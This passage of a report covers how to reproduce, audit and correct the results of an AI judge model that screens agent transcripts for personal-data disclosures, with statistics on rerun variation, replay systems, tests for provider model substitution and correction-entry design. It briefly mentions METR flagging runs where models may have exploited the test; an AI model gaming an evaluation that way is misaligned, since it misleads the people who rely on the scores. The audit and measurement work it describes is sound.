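Most of the changes came from a minority of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. For the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Overall scores were much steadier than individual verdicts. For all four of Ayyagari's judge models, no candidate model switched between beating and losing to the reference model overall, although some closely matched candidates swapped ranks. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, had a similar result when GPT-4o Mini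 scored samples of 200 answers per task ten times. The variation was small compared with the full range of scores but about as large as typical gaps between neighbouring models.

Other studies give both higher and lower figures. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading judge models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts in two tests, one that repeated the same prompt at temperature 0 and one that added a random string to the prompt. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent of the three judge models on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, but it gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of the cases.

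At the other extreme, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) repeated 100 comparisons with four small open-weight models and found no changed verdicts. But swapping the order of the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the model. A judge model can therefore give the same verdict on every rerun and still be influenced by something irrelevant, such as answer order.

Two runs over the company's 940 completed transcripts would disagree on about 46 of them at Gemini's Arena-Hard rate, and on about one at Claude Haiku's rate. These rates come from choosing between two good answers, which is probably harder than noticing that an agent has read out a stranger's phone number, so neither figure is a forecast for the company's check. The company has to measure the rate for its own check and report it with the results.

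### Causes that a record can expose

How much a complete record reveals about these causes depends largely on who runs the judge model:

| Cause | Company runs the model | Provider runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompt, temperature or seed | Visible | Visible |
| Different tool reply or web page | Visible if the company stored it | Visible if the company stored it |
| Different model version | Visible from the digest of the model file | Visible only if the provider reports it |
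| Lower precision | Visible from the model file and server settings | Visible only if the provider discloses it |
| Different GPUs or serving software | Visible | Usually hidden |
| Different batch | Visible only in a detailed server log | Hidden |

The batch is the hardest to record. Servers let requests join and leave a batch while others are still in progress, so a reply of several hundred tokens may pass through many different batches. To recreate them, the company would need a log of every step and the text of every other request in those batches. A provider's customers can't get this information, since the other requests belong to other people. It is much easier to use batch-invariant software, because the record then needs to include only the exact software version and the fact that its batch-invariant mode was on.

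When the visible fields all match, the reviewer can repeat the check to see whether ordinary variation between runs could explain why her first rerun differed from the record. Suppose she runs T-0417 twenty times in one afternoon. If she gets FAIL 15 times and PASS five times, ordinary variation is enough to explain the difference. If she gets PASS all twenty times, something has probably changed since September 14, such as the hardware, the precision or the model behind the name, but she can't tell which. The difference could still be due to chance, because an answer with a 5% probability on each run fails to appear in about 36% of 20-run series.

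Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the company can store them with the raw output. If FAIL had a probability of 51%, the reviewer would know that the verdict was nearly a tie. A probability of 99% is less informative if the judge model explained its reasons before giving the verdict, because the explanation has usually settled the answer by then. A rerun with one different word early in the explanation could lead to the opposite verdict, also with a probability of 99%.

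## What a reviewer can reproduce when answers vary

When a rerun changes the verdict on T-0417, the cause may be ordinary variation, but if the reviewer accepted that explanation for every difference, no rerun could contradict a record. How closely her results should match the company's depends on how much of the check she repeats.

### Four levels of reproduction

| Level | What the reviewer does | What she needs | Expected match |
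|---|---|---|---|
| Recount | Recalculates the totals from the stored results | Scope list, result for each case | Exact |
| Rescore | Applies the parser and scoring code to the stored replies | Raw outputs, code, package versions | Exact |
| Rerun | Sends the stored inputs to the same model again | Full prompts, settings, tool replies, access to the model | Statistical |
| Independent check | Has a different model or team apply the rule | Transcripts, rubric | Statistical |

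A recount shows whether the reported figures follow from the stored results. If the company reported 850 passes and the file contains 851, one number is wrong, and variation in the judge model can't explain the difference.

Rescoring runs the parser again on the judge model's stored replies, which shows whether the recorded results follow from them. The parser is ordinary code, so it should give the recorded result for all 940 replies. If any result differs, the reviewer may have the wrong version of the parser, or someone may have edited the results. Rescoring is exact only if the scoring code doesn't call a model. When a judge model grades an AI system's stored answers, grading them again means rerunning the judge model, and the grades may change.

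A rerun shows whether the judge model, as it runs today, gives similar results, but sometimes the original conditions no longer exist. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites Google documentation that says Gemini models from 3.6 Flash onward ignore temperature and two other settings that control randomness. For these models, "temperature 0" in the record would describe what the company requested but not how the model chose its words.

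An independent check shows whether the finding depends on one model or one team's choices. It doesn't need the original prompt or parser, and a team that writes its own is less likely to repeat a mistake in them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyses the error in benchmark scores assigned by a judge model and separates out the part that comes from how a particular judge model treats a particular system. Adding judge models reduces this part, but adding test items doesn't. Similarly, a judge model that mistakes the company's own branch addresses for customers' addresses would do so as readily in 10,000 transcripts as in 1,000. A second judge model might draw attention to the problem by disagreeing, although the disagreement alone wouldn't show which model was right.

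It makes sense to do the recount and the rescore first, since they take almost no effort. A reviewer who went straight to a rerun with a newer parser couldn't tell whether a changed result came from the judge model or the parser.

### A rerun of the 910 decided transcripts

Suppose the reviewer reruns the check on the 910 transcripts that passed or failed. Fifteen passes become failures, and 12 failures become passes:

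| | Rerun: passed | Rerun: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally passed | 835 | 15 | 850 |
| Originally failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 847 | 63 | 910 |

The pass count falls only from 850 to 847, and the pass rate from 93.4% to 93.1%, because almost as many transcripts changed from fail to pass as from pass to fail. But 27 transcripts changed result, including 12 of the 60 that originally failed. If the company used the first run to decide which customers to notify, a fifth of the transcripts on its list would be ones that passed in the second run.

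Raw agreement is the share of transcripts with the same result in both runs:

(835 + 48) ÷ 910 = 97.0%

This figure is high partly because nearly all the transcripts pass. Two runs that ignored the transcripts altogether and picked 60 and 63 failures at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given the totals of each run:

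pₑ = (850 ÷ 910) × (847 ÷ 910) + (60 ÷ 910) × (63 ÷ 910) = 0.874

κ = (0.970 − 0.874) ÷ (1 − 0.874) ≈ 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge model's two runs disagree on 27 transcripts, about 76% fewer than the roughly 115 expected by chance.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of transcripts that fail. If about half of the 910 transcripts had failed in each run and 27 results had changed, raw agreement would still be 97.0% but kappa would be 0.94. Kappas from different collections are therefore hard to compare. The table of counts avoids this difficulty, and it shows that 20% of the failures changed, compared with only 1.8% of the passes.

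If a reviewer reran only the 60 failures to save money, she would find that 48 recurred but miss the 15 passes that now fail. She could then report that the problem was smaller than the company had thought.

### Whether 27 changes are too many

A reviewer needs to know how often the check gives different answers under the same conditions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that an evaluator can't calculate this noise from a single run, and uses three in its own design.

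Suppose the company had run the check twice on September 14 and found that 3% of the results differed. A later rerun of 910 transcripts should then produce about 27 changes. The number would vary by chance, usually between 17 and 37, so the 27 changes the reviewer found would be unremarkable. If only 0.5% had differed, she should expect four or five changes, and 27 would suggest that the model or the system around it had changed since September.

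A reviewer can also use McNemar's test, which compares how many results changed in each direction. If both runs come from the same process, each changed result is equally likely to go from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Among 27 changes, a split of 15 to 12 is ordinary, but a split of at least 24 to 3, in either direction, would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 times. It could mean that the provider had replaced the model with a stricter one, or that someone had turned failures in the record into passes. The test wouldn't catch someone who altered only five results, because those wouldn't stand out among the 27.

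The reviewer should compare verdicts rather than the wording of the replies. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) repeated model calls 50 times and grouped the outputs both by exact text and by whether a judge model considered them equivalent. By meaning, the outputs agreed more than 99% of the time. However, comparing by meaning adds another model whose answers can also vary. The transcript run avoids this because its verdict is a single word.

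### Planning for different answers

It is better to decide how to handle variation before the run than to argue about it afterwards. For its next run, the company could put a plan like this in the record:

```
repeats      5 per transcript, all replies kept
result       failed if at least 3 replies fail the transcript
             passed if at least 3 replies pass it
             inconclusive if all 5 give verdicts without such a majority
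             not assessed if fewer than 5 give a verdict
rerun        5 new replies per transcript, same rule
tolerance    at most 2% of decided results may change
basis        pilot on 200 randomly chosen transcripts
report       pass rate, table of changes, votes per transcript
fixed        2026-10-01, before the run
```

A majority rule makes results steadier but not necessarily more accurate, because it strengthens whatever answer the judge model usually gives. Suppose a transcript contains a disclosure, and each reply from the judge model has an 80% chance of detecting it and failing the transcript. A majority of five replies would then fail the transcript 94% of the time. If each reply had only a 40% chance of detecting the disclosure, a majority of five would fail the transcript just 32% of the time.

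The tolerance has to apply to the final results after voting, which change less often than single replies. The company also has to record the tolerance before anyone sees the rerun. Otherwise, it could always choose a limit just above the number of changes it got. A pilot on a random sample reduces the number of calls. The 200 transcripts need two sets of five replies each, which is 2,000 calls.

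Keeping every reply lets a reader distinguish a case that fails 5–0 from one that fails 3–2. The company can send the 3–2 cases to a person and act on the others.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that NIST treat repeated runs as a basic requirement in tests of AI agents, rather than an optional setting, and ask for each task's variance across runs as well as the mean. The recommendations draw on a study of 14 models with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs per task.

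Their reason is that agents with the same average score can behave differently. Suppose two agents each solve 80 of 100 tasks on average. One fails the same 20 tasks every time, so its developers know what to fix and its users know what to avoid. The other has a 20% chance of failing any task. Over five runs it would fail about 67 of the 100 tasks at least once, and nobody could predict which ones. The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks.

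### Choosing the best of several runs

Several runs also give the company several results to choose from. The two runs of the 910 transcripts support four different pass rates:

| Rule | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in at least one run | 862 | 94.7% |
| Original run only | 850 | 93.4% |
| Rerun only | 847 | 93.1% |
| Passed in both runs | 835 | 91.8% |

Any of these can be a sensible rule if the company chose it beforehand. A company that wants to avoid releasing personal data might require a pass in both runs. But if it chooses the rule after seeing the results and then reports 94.7%, the reader will mistake a favourable selection for an ordinary measurement.

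The effect grows with the number of attempts. If the judge model detects a disclosure 80% of the time, the transcript has a 20% chance of passing in one attempt. If the company keeps the best of three attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and with five attempts it is 67%. The same applies to a whole run that must reach a threshold. If one run has a 30% chance of reaching it, the chance that at least one of five independent runs does is 83%.

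### Variation between cases and between repeats

More repeats and more transcripts reduce different kinds of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things an average score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have contained.

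The company faces the same choice. It may want to know how the judge model would rate these 910 transcripts on average over many runs, or how it would rate service calls like these in general. If n is the number of transcripts and k the number of repeats, the squared standard errors of the average are:

these transcripts: W ÷ (n × k)

similar transcripts: B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)

W is the average variance between repeats on the same transcript. B is the variance between transcripts, which arises because some are more likely to pass than others. The rerun provides an estimate of both. If a transcript passes with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. W is therefore half the disagreement rate of 3.0%, or about 0.015. The total variance at a pass rate of 93.2% is about 0.063, which leaves 0.048 for B, so about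 76% of the variation is between transcripts. Kappa gives the same figure because it estimates this share when two runs have nearly the same totals.

The 95% margins of error for the pass rate are then roughly:

| Repeats | These 910 transcripts | Similar transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.8 points | ±1.6 points |
| 5 | ±0.4 points | ±1.5 points |

Five repeats halve the uncertainty about these transcripts but barely reduce the uncertainty about calls in general. To reduce that, the company needs more transcripts. The right-hand column is also valid only if the 910 transcripts are a random sample of such calls, and they may not be, because they all come from a single August.

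Evaluators often use only the simple formula behind the ±1.6, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n. NIST warns in *New Report*, its summary of the publication, that this formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. With data from 22 models on three benchmarks, these gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

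Separating B from W can also show differences that an average hides. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. Answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but performance varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore be more useful for the logic task, and adding questions would be more useful for the table task.

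### Replaying stored replies

In a replay, the reviewer runs the company's program again, but software returns the stored reply whenever the program calls the judge model. The replay reproduces everything that happens after the reply, such as parsing and counting. It gives no new evidence about the judge model. A thousand replays of T-0417 would produce a thousand failures, even if the live model passed the transcript half the time. A replay also can't test a new prompt, because the stored replies were generated from the old one.

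Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes an experimental system that records the runs of AI agents and offers four ways of going back to them:

| Mode | Model calls | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | None; displays the recorded steps | None |
| Mocked | Stored replies | Live |
| Exact | Live, with the same model and environment | Live |
| Semantic | Live, possibly with another model; compares meaning | Live |

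Only NovaFabric's mocked mode is a replay as defined above, although NovaFabric uses that word for all four modes. Exact mode corresponds to a rerun. Semantic mode also corresponds to a rerun or, if it uses another model, to part of an independent check. Exact mode does not start if it can't restore the original conditions, for instance because the recorded software image is no longer available, which is safer than silently running something else.

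Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested the mocked mode on ten recorded scenarios. None of the ten replays called a live model, but only two finished within the 300-second limit. The other eight got stuck on connections to other computers because NovaFabric stored the tools' replies but did not use them, so the agent program contacted the real tools again. A separate test with one model call and one tool call confirmed this cause. The program received the stored model reply and then tried to connect to the recorded machine.

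In the transcript run, a replay of this kind would send each look-up to the current customer database. If an agent sends emails or deletes files, replaying it with live tool calls could do damage. NovaFabric therefore records how far-reaching each tool's effects are and replaces tools above a permitted level with stubs that do nothing.

The evaluation also found that the replay records wrongly listed the recorded tool calls as served from storage when the program had made them live. Seyedkazemi Ardebili fixed this, but a similar error remained in forensic mode, which executes nothing but still counts model calls as served from storage. A reviewer who relies on a replay should therefore check which calls the software actually replaced. The results come from the system's own developer, who did not measure whether repeated mocked replays give identical output.

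### Checking which model a provider served

A rerun can give a different answer because the provider has since changed the model, or never served the one it named. If the software is batch-invariant and the hardware is identical, a reviewer could require the outputs to match exactly. Otherwise, she needs a test that tolerates rounding differences but detects a different model.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test for models whose weights (the numbers that define the model) are available. The tester feeds the prompt and the provider's reply into a trusted copy of the model. For each token in the reply, the copy calculates which token it would have chosen with the same random seed, and how much higher that token scores than the provider's. When both sides run the same model honestly, over 98% of the tokens match. The tester averages the score gaps over many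 tokens and flags the provider if the average is larger than in honest runs on different hardware.

For a model quantised to 4 bits, the test separated faulty from honest batches almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 out of 1 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Smaller deviations were harder to detect. Lower precision in the model's stored intermediate values typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when both sides used the same set-up, but not when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

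This method is useful for evidence records because it works on stored replies. At temperature 0 it doesn't need a seed. If the judge model's weights are public, the reviewer can test the 940 replies from September 14 instead of whatever the provider serves now. At about ten tokens each, those replies would give her over 9,000 tokens to test.

Other tests compare the statistical pattern of the text and don't need a shared seed. Model equality testing compares samples from the provider with samples from a trusted copy. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, this method detected a range of distortions with a median power (the probability of detecting a deviation that exists) of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from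 the provider, which it compares with many replies from a local copy.

Adapted versions of both tests did much worse in *API-TAIL* (2026), which considers a provider that answers only 10% of requests with a cheaper model. It also allows for honest providers that use different temperatures, repetition penalties or default instructions. When the alarm threshold allowed for all these settings, the tests had zero power with 200 requests. This is consistent with the 77.4%, because the deviation was smaller and the range of honest behaviour was wider.

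API-TAIL's own method measures how surprising each reply is to a trusted copy of the model. It then finds the single temperature that makes the whole batch look as normal as possible, which accounts for most honest differences in settings, and counts the replies that still stand out. On 26 services that appeared to be honest, it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. Substitution was tested in simulations that mixed real replies from the substitutes with locally generated ones. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution with a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. It almost entirely missed one substitute, an earlier release of the same model from the developer's own platform, where its power was zero at 10% substitution even with 400 requests.

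Even a low false alarm rate matters when audits are repeated. If the company audited an honest provider every month at the worst rate of 6.9%, it would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, assuming independent audits. *KBF* (2026), another auditing method, treats false positives as the most important error because a false accusation harms an honest provider. The same caution applies to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested three unofficial resellers of well-known models. It found statistically distinct output for several of them, with a false alarm rate of 5% per test, and supported this finding with a separate identification method.

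If a judge model's weights are secret, the company can compare the provider's replies only with earlier replies from the same provider. *From Models to Services* notes that this detects drift but can't establish which model originally answered. The comparison also requires several stored replies per prompt, so it is possible only if the company kept the replies from repeated runs.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ventor-QTest* that a test based on text alone can reject the claim that a service behaves like the reference on the tested prompts, but can't identify which component changed or whether the provider meant to change it. A provider may use different machines at different times, so a result covers only the period of the test. It may also recognise test prompts and send those to the genuine model. Wu and colleagues therefore advise keeping the model name that a provider returns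 as evidence, without treating it as proof. A deviation doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. Across seven routes to hosted DeepSeek models, they found little relation between the size of the deviation and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. If the reviewer's test flags a deviation, she still has to look at the 27 changed transcripts to find out whether it affected the verdicts.

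## Keeping corrections beside the original results

Sometimes a reviewer disagrees with a record because the check was wrong. Suppose the reviewer reads the 60 failed transcripts and finds ten in which the agent gave out only the company's public telephone number. The company's rubric, version 3.1, counted every number except the caller's own as personal data, because nobody had thought of the public number. The ten failures should be passes, and the quickest fix is to replace "failed" with "passed" in the results file.

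The file would then be right about those ten transcripts, but it would contain 50 failures where the company's report to its managers has 60. A later reviewer couldn't tell whether the report was wrong, someone had tampered with the file, or the company had corrected an honest mistake. She also couldn't trace the people who relied on the first results. If team leaders had already reprimanded ten agents for reading out the switchboard number, the company would owe those agents an apology, but the file would no longer show which calls they had taken. A rerun with rubric 3.1 would make the company look worse, because most of the ten transcripts would probably fail again.

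### The correction entry

The company can avoid this by leaving the first result alone and adding a correction entry, a dated and signed-off addition that replaces the result for use. All the details here are invented:

```
entry       C-1
replaces    results of the run of 2026-09-14 for 10 transcripts,
            list attached
old value   failed
new value   passed
reason      rubric 3.1 treated the company's public telephone
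            number as personal data
evidence    rubric 3.2; the 10 transcripts with the number marked;
            list of all transcripts that contain the number
author      R. Osei
approver    L. Brandt, data protection officer
time        2026-09-28, 15:04 UTC
totals      before: 850 passed, 60 failed, 30 inconclusive,
            60 not assessed
            after:  860 passed, 50 failed, 30 inconclusive,
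            60 not assessed
```

The old value is already in the original results, but repeating it in each correction lets the program catch conflicting corrections. If two employees correct the same transcript on the same afternoon, the old value in the second correction won't match the current result, and the program can refuse that correction until somebody has looked at both.

The reason and the evidence are separate fields because a reason without evidence is only a claim. A reviewer can check the marked transcripts to see that the agent disclosed nothing else. T-0417 isn't among the ten because the look-up tool showed that the number in that call belonged to another customer.

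The approver should be someone who doesn't benefit from the change, which rules out the head of customer service. At the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, an auditor who adds to a finished audit file must similarly get the engagement leader's approval. The auditor must also document that approval, the specific reasons for the addition, and who made and reviewed it.

The entry includes the totals because many readers will never look at a single transcript:

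| | Passed | Failed | Inconclusive | Not assessed | Passed ÷ decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 850 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 93.4% |
| Corrected | 860 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 94.5% |

Both rows add up to 1,000. The lower bound on the share of all 1,000 transcripts that meet the rule rises from 85.0% to 86.0%, and the upper bound rises from 94.0% to 95.0%. If the company has already published 93.4%, it should publish both the original and corrected rates with the entry number, so that a reader who remembers the first figure can trace the change.

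### Deriving the current result

A program can produce the current results by starting from the original results and applying the entries in order, so nobody needs to maintain a separate "current" file by hand. For each transcript, the current result is the new value in the latest entry still in force, or the original result if there is none.

Corrections can be wrong too, so an entry can stop being in force. Suppose that in transcript T-0208 the agent says, "It's the usual address, number 14", and the check was inconclusive. An employee looks up the caller, concludes that the address is the caller's own, and adds entry C-2, which changes the result to "passed". A week later a colleague notices that the employee had opened the account of a different customer with the same name. She leaves C-2 in the record and adds C-3, which withdraws C-2 and gives the reason.

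| After | Result for T-0208 | Passed | Failed | Inconclusive | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | Inconclusive | 850 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| C-1 | Inconclusive | 860 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| C-2 | Passed | 861 | 50 | 29 | 60 |
| C-3 | Inconclusive | 860 | 50 | 30 | 60 |

The last row has the same totals as the row for C-1, but the record still shows that for one week the company counted T-0208 as a pass. If C-2 had replaced an earlier correction instead of the original result, withdrawing C-2 would have restored that correction.

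Someone might also withdraw a withdrawal, so the program can work backwards from the newest entry and treat each entry as in force unless a later entry that is in force withdraws it. If a new entry, C-4, withdrew C-3, then C-3 would no longer be in force, C-2 would apply again, and T-0208 would be a pass.

The program can also ignore every entry after a chosen date. A reviewer who wants to know what the team leaders saw on September 20 gets the 60 original failures, because C-1 dates from September 28.

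### Rules for amendments in three fields

Drug regulators, laboratories and auditors all have rules for changing a finished record. In the United States, 21 CFR 11.10(e) covers electronic records required by Food and Drug Administration regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), calls for secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operators' entries and of actions that create, modify or delete records. Under the same rule, "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the record. Buta writes on the blog of the industry association ISPE that many teams only log who changed what and when. In his reading, the most important parts of the rule are the word "secure" and the sentence about not obscuring earlier information.

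ISO's catalogue lists the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, as still in force. NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), a summary by Australia's accreditation body, explains that a laboratory must be able to trace an amended technical record back to earlier versions or the original observations. It must keep both the original and the amended data, with the date, what changed and who was responsible.

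Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that changes a report already sent to a customer must identify the change and, where appropriate, include the reason. If it issues a complete new report, it must refer to the one it replaces. However, European Accreditation's *50.1 Question on Amendments to reports (ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.8.8)* includes an answer from the standard's maintenance group that the new report need not show what has changed, so a customer who wants to know has to compare the two.

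Under AS 1215, an audit firm must assemble its final file within 14 days of releasing its report. The PCAOB requires any later addition to carry the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. The amendments due in December 2026 do not change this requirement. The limit used to be 45 days, according to the Federal Register (2024), and CPA Practice Advisor's *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* reports that the PCAOB wanted to leave less time for improper alteration. Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB addresses alteration of documentation* describes a 2016 warning, issued after enforcement staff found that auditors had deleted, added or altered papers before handing them to the PCAOB.

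| | 21 CFR 11.10(e) | ISO/IEC 17025, technical records | AS 1215, after closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier content | Must stay visible | Original and amended data kept | No deletion |
| When | Date and time, recorded by the computer | Date | Date |
| Who | Not stated in this paragraph | Person responsible | Person who prepared the addition |
| Why | Not required | Not required | Required |

None of these provisions requires an approver or recomputed totals, so the company's correction entry is stricter than any of them. A closing date is worth borrowing, but a company that runs an automated check doesn't need 14 days. Its program has written the files by the time the run ends, so every later change can go into a correction entry.

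### Score edits in Inspect

Inspect has much of this built in. Its `edit_score` function changes one sample's score and stores the new value with an author and a reason. The score's history keeps the original score first, followed by each edit. Inspect also records the edit in the sample's event log, so it appears in the log viewer. The documented example doesn't include an approver, but the company could put one in the reason.

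Inspect recalculates the aggregate metrics after each score edit. A user with many scores to change can switch this off and recalculate once at the end. If the user forgets to recalculate, the log will contain the edited scores but the old pass rate. A reviewer can catch this by recounting the passes, and can recover the original rate from the first value in each score's history.

These changes stay in memory until the user calls a second function, `write_eval_log`, which overwrites the file the log was read from unless she gives another location. Anyone with permission to write the file can remove an edit from the history or restore an older copy, and detecting this requires checking the file against a digest stored elsewhere. The editing function doesn't lock the file, although Inspect's documentation calls its list of changes to tags and metadata "append-only". That term describes only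 how the function behaves. It would be safer to write the edited log to a new file and make the original read-only.

Edits can also disappear by accident. If two people open the same log and save their changes one after the other, the second save overwrites the first person's edits. For logs on Amazon S3, `write_eval_log` offers conditional writes, which go ahead only if the stored file is still the version the user expects. Software faults can also hide edits. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), a score edit that cleared a field used to read back as "UNCHANGED", so a reader would have thought a deleted explanation was still in place. Version 0.3.286 fixed this.

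### METR's revised time horizons

In March 2026 METR corrected figures that people had already quoted widely. They were time horizons, the same measure it later struggled to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR obtains them by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success p from the time t that a person needs for the task:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had also contained a penalty on β², which made all the curves slightly too flat. For a strong model, most tasks in the test are shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task. The penalty therefore tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing it reduced the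 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Readers can still see many of the earlier figures. METR published a chart of the old and corrected values for all its models. The analysis code and raw data are also public. The code still includes the penalty, but with a setting of 100,000 instead of 10, which makes its effect negligible. Changing the setting back to 10 should reproduce the old figures.

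METR's first time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added on February 20, is harder to find. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*, a secondhand source, gives it as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected value is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower and well inside that interval. The update list in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the change in a single line dated March 3, without values. The full explanation followed on March 20.

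A version number doesn't always show whether a result has been corrected. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and gave the new results their own version number. METR's page still offers the 1.0 series separately. A correction in March didn't get a new number, so a figure labelled "1.1" may come from before or after it, and a quoted figure needs a date to show which.

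### ARC Prize's new scoring rule

ARC Prize, an organisation that publishes tests of AI systems, changed its scores because it changed its scoring rule. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and the scoring compares a system's actions with those of human players. At the launch on March 25, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Chollet (2026), in the paper that introduces the test, wrote only that frontier systems scored below 1%.

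On April 14 the baseline for each level changed from the second-best human player to the median one, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The highest possible score for a level rose from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline. Suppose the score were just the human's number of actions divided by the system's. If the second-best person needed 20 actions, the median person 30 and the system 60, the change of baseline would raise the system's score from 33% to 50%, even though its moves were the same.

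The launch post still has the 0.26% score, and the changelog gives the old and new scoring rules side by side, but without any scores or a reason for the change. A reader who compares the 0.26% with a score from May can't tell from these two pages how much of the difference comes from better models. ARC Prize also replaced several games with new versions on the same day, so a rerun would use some different games as well as a different scoring rule. If ARC Prize has kept the action counts for each level from the March runs, it can apply the new formula to them without rerunning any models.

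The 0.26% was correct under the rule at the time. In the company's record, a rule change like this would require a new rubric version and a second set of results under it, with both sets labelled. Calling the second set a "correction" would wrongly suggest that the first was a mistake.

### Correcting only the unwelcome results

Entry C-1 has a weakness that none of its fields would reveal without the list of transcripts in the evidence. The reviewer found the mistake by reading the failures, and people who want a better pass rate will read the failures too. Suppose that, apart from the ten false alarms, the judge model had missed a disclosure in 17 of the 850 passes:

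| What the company reviews | Passed | Pass rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 850 | 93.4% |
| Only the failures | 860 | 94.5% |
| All decided transcripts | 843 | 92.6% |

Every change in the second row is correct, but the resulting rate is further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Selective correction is therefore hard to detect from the entries alone, because each entry will appear sound when checked.

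After correcting a faulty rule, the company should apply the new rule to every case it affects, and choose those cases by something other than their results. It could search all 1,000 transcripts for its public number. Suppose 180 contain the number, of which 160 had passed, 13 had failed, one was inconclusive and six were unassessed. A person reads the 13 failures and finds that three also contain a real disclosure, so only the other ten results change. The 160 passes stand because the new rule is more lenient. The inconclusive result also stands, because the doubt about it concerns an address, and the six unassessed transcripts still need a first check. The evidence field should list all 180 transcripts, including the 170 that didn't change.

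Rerunning the whole collection with rubric 3.2 would be of limited use, because the ten genuine corrections would be mixed with changes that the new rubric didn't cause. In the earlier rerun, 27 of the 910 decided transcripts changed even though the rules stayed the same. The search also won't find the 17 missed disclosures, because they are unrelated to the telephone number. To find them, somebody has to read passes as well as failures, or at least a random sample of both.

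METR removed the penalty from the curves of all its models, which is the right way to correct a shared method. Its routine review of individual runs is more selective. METR flags runs that may have exploited the test, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. Rescoring mostly turns successes into failures. METR is less likely to flag a run that failed because of a faulty task, although it also fixes broken tasks and checks whether the model had a large enough token budget.

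A team can also be selective about which flaws count as mistakes. In the same note, METR tried other reasonable ways of calculating the horizons. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR reported that figure as an alternative but didn't adopt it. If METR had instead picked whichever option gave the number it preferred and called that a correction, it would still have had a respectable reason for each step.

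Earlier runs need the same treatment. According to NATA, ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to analyze the impact on previous work when they find work that does not conform to procedure. If the company had also used rubric 3.1 for July's calls but corrected only August's results, its pass rate would appear to improve from July to August even if the agents had done nothing differently.

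## Checking that records have not been changed

A correction entry preserves the earlier result only if nobody edits the file that contains it. To check this, the reviewer needs a comparison value, usually a digest, that someone editing the file couldn't also replace.

### Who might alter the record

| Who | Possible reason | Who should hold the comparison value |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who breaks into the file server | To hide which transcripts he copied | Someone whose system the intruder can't reach from that server |
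| An employee | The head of customer service wants fewer failures | A colleague who doesn't report to her |
| The company | A regulator has asked for the record | Someone outside the company |

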